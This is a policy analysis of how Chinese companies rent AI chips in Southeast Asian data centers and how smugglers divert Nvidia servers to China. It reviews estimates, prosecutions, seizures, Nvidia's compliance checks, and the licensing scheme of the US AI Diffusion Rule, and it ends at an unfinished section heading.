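| Renter | Chips | Place | Reported use | H100e | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
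| Unnamed developer | About 300 servers | Malaysia | Training one model | 2,400 if each server held eight H100s | 2.7 years |
| INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwell | Jakarta, Indonesia | AI for finance and health | 5,750 | 13 months |
| ByteDance, planned | 36,000 B200 | Malaysia | Research outside China; serving customers worldwide | 90,000 | 26 days |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200 | Japanese provider | No public detail | 37,500 | 2 months |
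| Alibaba | No public count | Southeast Asia | Training language models | Unknown | Unknown |

Tan writes that INF Tech had "orders of magnitude" fewer chips than it would need to train a new leading model, which is true if the comparison is with the largest US clusters. But INF Tech's chips could have performed 10^26 FLOP in a little over a year, so the company was limited more by time than by capability. ByteDance's planned cluster could do the same work in under a month.

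### What an analyst can learn from outside

Journalists found these cases mainly through people who took part in them. Without such a source, an analyst has to start from public records, which were not designed to identify who uses a chip.

**Import statistics** show when large numbers of chips enter a country. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in the whole of 2024, according to Taiwan's trade administration. Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip, servers included, and the reported cost of ByteDance's project comes to about $70,000 per chip. At those prices, $3.4 billion would buy between 49,000 and 78,000 chips. These are upper limits, because the customs category includes other processors. The statistics also don't show who uses the chips or whether they stayed in Malaysia.

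Company sales figures are a worse guide to where chips end up. Nvidia assigns revenue to the place where it bills the customer, so the rise in Singapore's share from 8.5% to about 18% in one year may look more suspicious than it is. Nvidia says that most of the goods billed to Singapore went to destinations other than China, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'* explains.

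**Power contracts** can be used to locate a large site and set a limit on what it can run, but they give little information about what is running now. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's 117 data centers had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. At 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, that would power about 19 million of them. Epoch AI estimates that the leading chip designers have supplied the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide. Most of Malaysia's figure must therefore be capacity reserved for future use or for ordinary servers, such as those that run social media and online shops.

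**Leases** come closer to identifying the user. Natixis matched data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia with their known owners and tenants, and estimated that 32% of the capacity in operation was linked to China. The share was above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand and around 15% in Singapore. If every tenant whose name isn't public were Chinese, the overall share would be 63%. Even when a lease is known, the tenant may not have installed AI chips. Classifying data centers by tenant can also make a landlord look more Chinese than it is. Natixis counts Bridge and DayOne, two of the biggest operators, as China-linked mainly because of their customers, since ByteDance is reportedly the largest tenant of each. Bain Capital owned Bridge when the Financial Times wrote about it.

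Bank loans are a promising source of information on who rents chips, because lenders want to know who will pay the rent. Banks have lent $48 billion to ASEAN data centers through syndicated loans since 2023. While lenders weighed the 2026 remote access rule, they froze a $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware that ByteDance used. The public learns such details only when someone reports a deal, but a regulator might be able to ask for them.

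**Ownership records** can show that a company has a Chinese parent, or that its parent is suspiciously missing from the records. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, used them to investigate Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and found a web of owners who may have ties to China. But a developer can easily defeat a simple search. In the hard-drive case, the developer's Malaysian company had local directors, and the registry named only an offshore parent. Ownership records also identify the owner of the servers, who may have no connection to the renter. Larger surveys have the same problem, including *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), whose dataset covers 775 data centers outside the United States.

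**Developers' own statements** are the most direct evidence of use, but the vaguest about quantity and place. The practitioners in Shanghai described a common practice without naming data centers. HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* reports that Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that Chinese companies still trained models on the latest Nvidia chips. Neither statement distinguishes rented chips from smuggled ones. Developers also have reasons to distort the truth, such as impressing investors or avoiding the attention of US officials.

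These kinds of evidence are most useful together. If chip imports jump, a new operator with no track record leases a building, and a lender names a Chinese tenant, an analyst has a strong case for an inquiry. Proving who rents the chips would still require the operator's contracts and usage records.

### How much computing power Chinese firms rent

Published estimates mostly cluster around one million H100e, but the evidence beneath them is thin.

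In spring 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms were renting about 1,026,000 H100e abroad, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It gave each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes, drew random values from those ranges many times (a Monte Carlo simulation), and scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered deals. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that the US company Oracle runs for ByteDance. Rented chips made up more than a third of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk thought Chinese firms could use in total.

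A ChinaTalk colleague reached the same total by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI companies need for their work. The two did not compare results until they had finished. But he called his method less precise and admitted that both methods could be wrong in ways that cancel out. His check also covers only the total, so it would miss an overestimate of renting offset by an underestimate of smuggling.

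King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a lower and an upper bound on China's rentals. The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracted chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent them out, which left 16 million, and then the share set aside for leading US AI developers, which left 11 million. After sorting the remaining buyers, King arrived at about 9 million available to rent. This figure counts all rentable chips, most of which are presumably used by customers outside China. The lower bound of 670,000 adds up the rentals that journalists and researchers have reported. King thinks the true figure is near the lower bound if those reports are accurate, but the lower bound leaves out any deals that remained secret.

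The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access gave Chinese firms about 1 million H100e that year out of a total of 4.6 million. It forecast 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. News accounts of the study differ on whether two-thirds or three-quarters of the rented power was in Southeast Asia. The forecast came before the 2026 remote access rule, so the 2027 figure is best read as what would have happened without the rule. Chinese firms tried to lock in foreign capacity before the rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), and afterwards Nvidia told partners it would pause server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

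These estimates draw on many of the same press reports, and two of them also use Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if their sources were independent. The four rentals in the table with a chip count total about 136,000 H100e, or 13% of ChinaTalk's figure, and ByteDance's share of that total was still only planned. The rest of ChinaTalk's figure comes from clusters whose size outsiders had to guess. A million H100e is a reasonable working figure, but an error of a factor of two in either direction would not be surprising.

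### Training, serving users and recommendation

Rented chips can train a model, run a finished model for users, or choose the next video in someone's feed. The distinction matters in law because US policy before November 2026 focused mainly on training. The May 2025 guidance warned about chips used to train Chinese models, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have required foreign data centers to promise not to let Chinese firms train large models. The 2026 rule's threshold is based on computing power instead.

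The companies seem to use foreign data centers for a mix of purposes. INF Tech and the developer with the hard drives rented chips for training. ByteDance planned to use its Malaysian cluster for research and to serve customers outside China. Thailand also approved a $24.8 billion project to add servers for TikTok, some of which presumably store videos or rank them for viewers. ByteDance would need much of that capacity near its foreign users even if it could buy any chip in China.

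ChinaTalk's figure of one million H100e does not separate these uses, so it can't be read as a million chips' worth of training. A count of chips by use would also soon go out of date, because an operator's customer can finish a training run and use the same chips to answer questions the next morning, without signing a new contract or moving a server.

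## Tracing chips that leave the lawful supply chain

When a Chinese developer rents chips in Johor, the chips stay at the address on the export records, but a smuggler moves chips without changing the records. An investigator who reads only the paperwork therefore finds what looks like an ordinary sale to an ordinary company. Following one server from the chip designer to the building where it is supposed to run helps show where its location can stop matching the records.

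### Where the record depends on the buyer's word

Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte usually put eight of Nvidia's chips in each server. They decide for themselves whether to sell directly to data center operators or through middlemen, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI servers used in Singapore allegedly using banned AI GPUs*. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the servers and to take part in inspections, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*.

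| Handover | What the record typically contains | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to server maker | Serial numbers, quantities, invoices | Both companies, separately |
| Server maker to distributor or direct customer | Serial numbers, delivery address, a signed statement of end use | The server maker up to delivery, the buyer after that |
| Distributor to declared end user | Resale invoice, sometimes another statement of end use | The distributor and its customer |
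| Declared end user to data center | Lease, power contract | The end user and its landlord |
| Data center, months later | An inspection report, if anyone inspects | The inspector, who needs the operator to open the door |

The first handover, from Nvidia to the server maker, is the easiest to check because each company keeps its own records and the serial numbers should match. After the server maker delivers the machine, nobody on the seller's side sees it unless someone visits.

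Billing addresses are little help in tracing smuggled chips. Singapore's government said that only 1% of Nvidia's chips physically came there for use in the country's data centers, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. That is far less than Singapore's share of Nvidia's billings. Companies lawfully order through Singapore offices for data centers elsewhere, and a smuggler's order would look much the same.

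Inspectors should see for themselves rather than take the buyer's word. But GZERO Media says that local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who have an incentive to sell, often do the inspections. It also cites a New York Times report that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

### What prosecutors allege and what defendants have admitted

The US Justice Department has brought roughly six chip smuggling cases, by GZERO's count, and prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have brought others under their own laws. An indictment is only an accusation, and accusations account for most of the money in the table below.

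| Case | Prosecuted in | Value | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | United States (Texas) | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | One man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; prosecutors had charged two other men by December |
| Super Micro employees | United States (New York) | About $2.5 billion sold to one buyer; at least $510 million of it allegedly diverted within weeks | Charges; one defendant pleaded not guilty, one is a fugitive |
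| Greg Lui | United States (California) | More than $300 million | Charges |
| 917 servers | Singapore | More than $100 million | Charges against five people and six companies |
| 74 servers | Taiwan | About $40 million | Charges |

Operation Gatekeeper has produced the firmest evidence of chip smuggling. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, admitted to smuggling and unlawful exports between October 2024 and May 2025. They and others falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. They exported or tried to export $160 million worth of chips, so less than that may have reached China. Investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

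Hsu and his company also received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. False shipping papers don't conceal such payments, because banks keep their own records of them. Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, whom prosecutors had charged but not convicted when the department announced the operation, allegedly worked with a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the California server maker Super Micro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that the three arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, while the real customers were in China. The Department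 of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes false documents, non-working replica servers that misled inspectors, and roundabout shipping routes.

Prosecutors specifically allege that between late April and mid-May 2025, Company-1 bought more than $510 million of servers that then went to China. They suggest that much of the rest of the $2.5 billion followed the same path, though news reports often describe the whole amount as smuggled. Prosecutors haven't yet had to prove either claim. Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the three men broke company policy.

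Super Micro had plenty of reason to be suspicious. Company-1 accounted for 5% of its revenue from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held shipments and began audits. Prosecutors say that Liaw and the Taiwan manager got the holds lifted and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. If that is right, the company's ordinary checks flagged the customer, and people inside the company overrode them.

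The indictment does not name Company-1, but Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it in May 2026 as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative. Bloomberg also reported that Alibaba was among the final customers. Alibaba denied any business with OBON, Super Micro or the brokers and said its data centers have never used banned Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. OBON's chief executive also denied involvement, according to HeadTopics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China*.

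Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says he used false paperwork and shipped through third countries. NDTV Profit identifies those countries as Malaysia and Singapore, and reports one order of 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. At that price, roughly $281,000 a server, $300 million would buy nearly 1,100 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server held eight.

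Two smaller US cases show how varied the buyers can be. In one, the Department of Justice alleges that four people used a Florida company with a real estate name as a front, and that two of their shipments took 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In the other, prosecutors charged two Americans and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send servers to China through a Thai company. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying that the "would-be smugglers" failed its checks and never got the chips.

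### The Singapore and Taiwan cases

The case of 917 servers is a Singapore prosecution, though news reports sometimes confuse it with the US ones. Singapore police allege that companies in the Aperia group told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers that went elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* dates these statements from November 2023 to February 2025. Two other companies then acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that Singapore charged a fifth person, an executive of both companies, in November 2026, and that he and the companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027.

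The number of servers is a poor guide to the number of AI chips. The 917 servers cost somewhat over $100 million in total, or about $109,000 each, well under half of what Lui paid for servers with H100s. Many were therefore probably cheaper machines with fewer or older chips, or none. Singapore's authorities say the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips, but don't claim that every server did. They also don't know where the servers went after Malaysia.

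Singapore does not enforce US export controls, so the alleged crime is fraud against the suppliers. An anonymous tip-off started the investigation. The 41 transactions ran from May 2024 to February 2025, the month Singapore first charged people in the case.

Taiwan's prosecutors have also pursued cases over false export documents. *Taiwan just busted an alleged Nvidia GPU smuggling ring* (Jacobs) describes an investigation in which they detained three people and seized about 50 servers. Officials suspected that an earlier shipment had gone to Japan and then Hong Kong. Most known routes run through Southeast Asia, and an importer in Japan would ordinarily attract less suspicion. In August 2026 authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers to China.

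### Seizures and a serial number in Shanghai

Physical evidence is scarcer than charges but harder to dispute. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 at Kuala Lumpur's airport on October 15. Outlook India reported that the second group was worth about $12.1 million and was listed in its papers as electronic components. Officials linked both seizures to a suspected syndicate behind five attempted shipments. They said the 30 servers were bound for another Asian country but did not name it.

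The 30 servers were worth about $400,000 each, so they were probably current AI machines. If all 102 seized servers held eight chips each, customs officers stopped about 800 chips. The seizures show that diversion happens in Malaysia and that officers sometimes catch it. They don't show what share gets through, because nobody knows how many shipments passed unopened.

Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced the serial numbers of a rack found in a Shanghai data center and learned that it had shipped the system to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025. The rack was built around 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Gigabyte had obtained the required export permits and signed agreements that barred resale to restricted destinations. Its spokesman gave this account on November 30, 2026, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. Gigabyte has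 asked the customer, which it did not name, to explain, and says it will stop supplying the customer if it confirms a breach.

Once someone had the serial numbers, it was quick to trace the rack to its first buyer, but the numbers did not show who moved it or how many other systems took the same route. Nothing in Gigabyte's file on the sale looked wrong until the rack turned up in Shanghai. Malaysia's trade minister has since asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks.

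Universities and research institutes in China have listed restricted Nvidia chips in public purchasing records through 2026. C4ADS searched such records and found 56 chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports. In trade data from 2022 to 2025, it also found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips passing through countries including Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, so it missed any sold as generic servers.

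### Megaspeed

The largest and least settled claim involves Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed joined Nvidia's program for cloud partners in 2023 and named Alibaba as an "anchor partner". In 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore had helped move about 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, into China. The report valued the chips at $7.5 billion or more and tied both Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, its subsidiary in Malaysia, to these companies. Outlook India notes that Reuters was unable to confirm the claims.

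The published figures are hard to reconcile. The Information's totals imply about $31,000 a chip, and at that price Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of known imports would come to some 147,000 chips. The claim of 240,000 could still be right, but even if all of those had gone on to China, the network would have needed nearly 100,000 more from other companies or from imports that C4ADS did not find. Some of Megaspeed's chips presumably stayed in Southeast Asia, since The Information also describes the network renting computing power to Chinese customers there.

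Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2026. Malaysia is investigating whether the subsidiary imported AI hardware and then exported it, and Megaspeed has announced an audit of its inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Singapore is investigating too. The Rakyat Post reports that financing documents tie the Gigabyte rack to a Shanghai facility associated with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Singapore's home affairs ministry has rejected a claim that the country's authorities investigated her over links to Chinese intelligence.

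An honest audit could settle much of this. Megaspeed should be able to match the serial numbers on its invoices to servers in its racks, and independent inspectors could repeat the check. Any missing servers would prove that chips had left, but investigators would still have to find out where they went.

### Comparing the servers with the electricity

A buyer without a building that can power its servers probably doesn't intend to run them. US officials have applied this reasoning to OBON, comparing the roughly 100 megawatts that the servers it bought would need with the capacity of Thailand's data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Dent (2026) in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

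The figure is easy to check roughly:

1. **Chips.** Indosat's purchase in Jakarta cost about $43,000 a chip with servers, and ByteDance's planned cluster about $70,000. At those prices, $2.5 billion buys between 36,000 and 58,000 chips.
2. **Power for H100s.** A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws about 25 megawatts before cooling, or 1.25 kilowatts a chip. OBON's purchase would then draw between 45 and 73 megawatts.
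3. **Power for B200s.** Nvidia rates a B200 at up to 1,000 watts and an H100 at up to 700. If the rest of the server scales in proportion, the range becomes 64 to 104 megawatts.

The indictment mentions H100, H200 and B200 chips, so the actual power use should fall between the second and third results, plus the power needed for cooling. The officials' figure of 100 megawatts is plausible.

Jones Lang LaSalle counted nearly 2,000 megawatts of combined data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in mid-2025. OBON's servers would have filled about 5% of that, and Thailand had only part of the total. A 100-megawatt data center also takes years to prepare and needs a grid connection and either a landlord or a construction permit, all of which leave evidence that a seller can ask about before shipping.

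The alleged smugglers seem to have expected questions about data center space. Prosecutors say they helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough for the servers it was buying. A seller gets better evidence by asking the utility or the landlord directly, because accepting a lease as proof means relying on the buyer's word.

A shortfall can have innocent explanations. A company may order servers before its building is ready, lawfully resell some to operators in other permitted countries, or spread them over many rented rooms. The comparison therefore justifies stopping shipments until the buyer accounts for the servers, but it doesn't prove that they went to China. It also doesn't work against small buyers. The 30 servers that Malaysia seized in October would have drawn about 300 kilowatts, which a modest commercial building can supply.

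Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, applies similar reasoning to whole countries. He told ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore (third), Malaysia (fourth), Thailand (fifth) and Indonesia (eighth) ranked among the top eight importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. He infers that demand from China had moved there, though lawful renting by Chinese developers would produce the same ranking. OBON's power needs are stronger evidence because they concern a single buyer and buildings whose existence can be checked.

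### Nvidia's position

Nvidia mainly argues that smuggling isn't worthwhile. It told the Associated Press, in *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), that unlawful diversion was "a losing proposition across the board" because Nvidia provides no service or support for smuggled systems. Its spokesman John Rizzo said in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the size and complexity of data centers make smuggling for them difficult and risky. Chief executive Jensen Huang has insisted that the big servers are too large to smuggle.

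Lack of support makes smuggled chips worth less. Hardware in large clusters fails often, and an owner who can't get replacement parts from Nvidia has to buy them on the black market or take them from other servers. But customers still buy smuggled chips, and Hsu's sent more than $50 million. The size of the servers is even less of an obstacle. The New York Times reported that the Taiwanese defendants allegedly moved theirs with forklifts and shipping containers, and the rack in Shanghai is among the largest systems that Nvidia sells.

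Nvidia also says its customer checks work. The Thai case in which the defendants got no chips supports this, but only for that case, because a smuggler who passes the checks appears in Nvidia's records as a satisfactory customer. Dent's article reports that US officials see gaps in the company's due diligence. After Bloomberg named OBON, Nvidia said it expects strict compliance from its partners at every level and works with the government to enforce the rules. Huang has put responsibility further down the supply chain, telling reporters that "Super Micro has to run their own company." Nobody has accused Nvidia of a crime in these cases.

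Nvidia seems to have taken smuggling more seriously over time. The Information reported in December 2024 that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. By July 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Vietnamese outlet Soha in *Chip AI vẫn tuồn vào Trung Quốc suốt nhiều năm*, Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved Asian customers that left out more than half of its earlier customers in Asia, although they could fix the problems and reapply. Nvidia staff now visit data centers, check contracts and interview end users, and the US Commerce Department oversees the work.

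Failing the new checks doesn't prove smuggling, since some customers may just have had poor paperwork. But industry sources told the Financial Times that the tightening caused a severe shortage of AI chips in China, and one executive said suppliers there had sold out of even low-end models. If the tightening did cause the shortage, sales through those customers had been supplying China on a large scale. The loss of smuggled chips can't fully explain the shortage, because Beijing was also withholding approval for lawful purchases of H200s and Chinese factories could not make enough chips.

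### How many chips smugglers have moved

Published estimates of the total measure different things over different periods.

| Estimate | What it counts | Figure | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), June 2025 | Chips smuggled to China in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000 | Scaling up from reported deals to deals that nobody reported |
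| US officials, reported by Bloomberg in October 2026 | Smuggled chips | 115,000 or more | Presumably limited to what officials know about |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled share of China's AI computing power | About a third, possibly more than half | Needs an estimate of everything else China has, including chips it makes itself |
| The Information, 2026 | One network's shipments | About 240,000 | Reuters could not verify it |

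CNAS, a Washington think tank, gives the most useful range because its width reflects how uncertain the evidence is, consisting largely of press reports and sellers' boasts. The top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, so the median of 140,000 chips should not carry much weight on its own.

The US prosecutions provide a lower bound for checking estimates of chip smuggling. Hsu's $160 million would buy about 5,100 chips at $31,000 each. Lui's alleged sales come to about 8,500 chips, and the $510 million of Super Micro servers to between 7,300 and 11,900. The total is 21,000 to 25,500 chips, or 49,000 to 72,000 if everything Company-1 bought is counted instead of only the $510 million.

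The officials' figure of 115,000 is well above even that, most likely because they know of diversions that have not led to charges. Prosecutors need evidence that will stand up in court and defendants they can arrest, and many of the people involved are in China. Officials who want more money and authority for enforcement also have some reason to prefer a large number.

Epoch AI's estimate looks much higher, partly because it measures computing power. ChinaTalk put the total available to Chinese firms at 2.8 million H100e, of which they rented about 1 million abroad. If Epoch's estimate that one third was smuggled applies to the remaining 1.8 million, smugglers supplied about 590,000 H100e. That could mean 590,000 H100s or only about 236,000 B200s, because one B200 counts as 2.5 H100e. Estimates of the same shipments can therefore differ by more than a factor of two, depending on whether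 they count chips or computing power. The mix of chips matters more each year as smugglers move to newer models.

All of these figures except CNAS's are also at least partly running totals. Some chips that smugglers delivered in 2023 will have failed by now, and Nvidia won't repair them, so fewer smuggled chips are still working in China than arrived. Nobody has published the size of the difference.

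A total above 100,000 smuggled chips by late 2026 seems more likely than not, given the officials' figure and the size of the Super Micro allegations, and several hundred thousand is plausible. Of the three large US cases, only Hsu's includes an admission, and it covers about 5,000 chips, some of which never left the United States.

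## Licensing chips by country: the AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

Before 2025, a supplier could ship AI chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore or Indonesia without a license, provided the buyer had no parent company in Macau or Country Group D:5. Chinese firms renting chips in Southeast Asia and smugglers routing chips through the region both relied on these license-free shipments. In its last full week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule to end them.

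BIS published the rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on January 15, 2025 in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal (90 FR 4544). According to FR Tracker's copy of the rule's opening pages (2025), exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and data center operators had until January 15, 2026 to meet the main security requirements.

### A license requirement for the whole world

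The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any country. National Law Review gives the main cutoff as a TPP of 4,800 per chip, less than a third of an H100's 15,832. BIS would treat an application differently depending on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. The table follows the copy of the regulatory text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

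| Group | Members | License terms | Limit on quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | No license for buyers located and headquartered in the group, once they signed a certification | None |
| Middle | Everyone else, including Malaysia, India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland | BIS would normally approve until the country reached its cap, then refuse | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 |
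| Embargoed | Macau and Country Group D:5 | BIS would normally refuse | Not applicable |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the middle group at about 120 countries. Each had the same cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), regardless of population. That equals about 49,900 H100 chips, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* rounds to 50,000. A government that gave the United States certain assurances on export controls and technology security could double its country's cap. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward the cap.

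The rule let each company outside the embargoed group receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and these chips did not count toward the country's cap. BIS counted chips by ultimate owner, so a company could not increase its allowance by creating subsidiaries. The buyer had to sign a statement that it had not exceeded the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

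### Approved data center operators

Operators that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user". BIS vetted applicants in advance, and suppliers no longer needed a license for each shipment to those it approved. Chips sent under either of the two kinds of approval did not count toward a country's cap.

**Universal approval** was for companies headquartered in the United States or the allied group. One approval covered data centers in every country outside the embargoed group. A company could put at most 25% of its total computing power outside the United States and the allied countries, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries. A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

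**National approval** was open to companies headquartered anywhere outside the embargoed group, and each approval covered one country. The limit for each company in each country rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5.06 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. An operator in the middle group also needed its government to reach an arrangement with the United States.

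The security conditions required operators to meet FedRAMP High, a US government standard for sensitive unclassified data, and to have an outside assessor confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Operators needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. They also had to screen staff for ties to Chinese military or intelligence bodies and remove Chinese-made AI chips and networking equipment that they depended on.

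Approved operators had to report twice a year how many chips they had at each site and how many they had lost, sold or moved. Operators with national approval also had to list their current customers and show they could verify that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested timing signals between a chip and a nearby secure server, since a long delay would be a sign that the chip had moved.

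These conditions would have given BIS much better information than an ordinary license application, which covered the buyer but not the people who would log in to the buyer's servers.

### Model weights and Chinese cloud customers

The rule also required a license to export the weights of the largest closed models, those whose weights are not published. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) gives the threshold as 10^26 training operations. The threshold could rise, because the control did not cover any model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best model with published weights. BIS would normally deny licenses to export controlled weights to companies headquartered outside the United States and the allied group.

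This gave BIS a way to regulate cloud services without calling them exports. The rule treated model weights trained on a cluster of US-controlled chips abroad as a product of that cluster, so the weights became subject to the EAR even if no American took part in the training. A Shenzhen developer that trained a closed model above the threshold in Malaysia would have needed a license to bring the weights to China, and BIS would normally have refused.

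BIS also added a warning sign for cloud providers. Anyone helping to train such a model for a company headquartered outside the allied group was to ask whether the customer intended to export it. A provider that did not ask risked aiding a violation. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) describes this as effectively restricting cloud services for Chinese AI developers. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the purpose more narrowly, as helping US providers with data centers in the United States when they train a model for a foreign company's American subsidiary.

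The rule limited operators more directly. Allied buyers who used the license exemption had to promise not to rent the chips to companies from outside the allied group for training models above the threshold. Approved operators could not train such a model in a middle-group country for anyone, including an American developer.

However, Chinese customers could still do a great deal:

- They could rent chips to run finished models. The conditions for approved operators expressly allowed this, and said BIS would prohibit it only if it imposed equivalent limits on data centers in the United States.
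- They could train models below the threshold.
- They could fine-tune a large model, meaning train it further for a particular purpose, as long as this took no more than 25% of the computing used for the original training.
- They could publish the weights, because the control covered only closed models. Several leading Chinese developers do publish theirs, so an operator would have had to judge a customer's intentions before the training run began.

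### A Malaysian operator that wants 20,000 H100s

Suppose the rule had been in force in June 2025, and a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese owners had ordered 20,000 H100s. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the order would have totaled about 317 million TPP.

1. **Yearly allowance.** The company could receive about 1,700 chips a year without a license. It would need almost twelve years to get the full order this way.
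2. **License.** The order would take 40% of Malaysia's cap for 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve it if enough of the cap remained. Two operators of this size would fit under the cap, but a third would not. If Malaysia doubled its cap through an agreement with Washington, four would fit and a fifth would just miss.
3. **National approval.** The company could have had up to 60,000 H100s in that quarter, so it would not need Malaysia's cap. But it would have to meet the security conditions, and Malaysia might first have to give assurances to the United States.

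At half their peak speed, 20,000 H100s would take just under four months to perform 10^26 operations. Under national approval, the company could not have hosted such a run in Malaysia, but it could have served ByteDance's app users there. Under an ordinary license, it would have faced only the conditions BIS chose to include.

After BIS stopped enforcing the rule, the same company could receive all 20,000 chips without a license, because Malaysia was not on the older list of countries for which BIS required one (King & Spalding sets out part of the list). The supplier still had to check that the company had no Chinese parent, and it could not knowingly supply chips for a forbidden military use. Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a license again, because the 2026 remote access rule explicitly covers Malaysia.

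### The case for the rule and the objections to it

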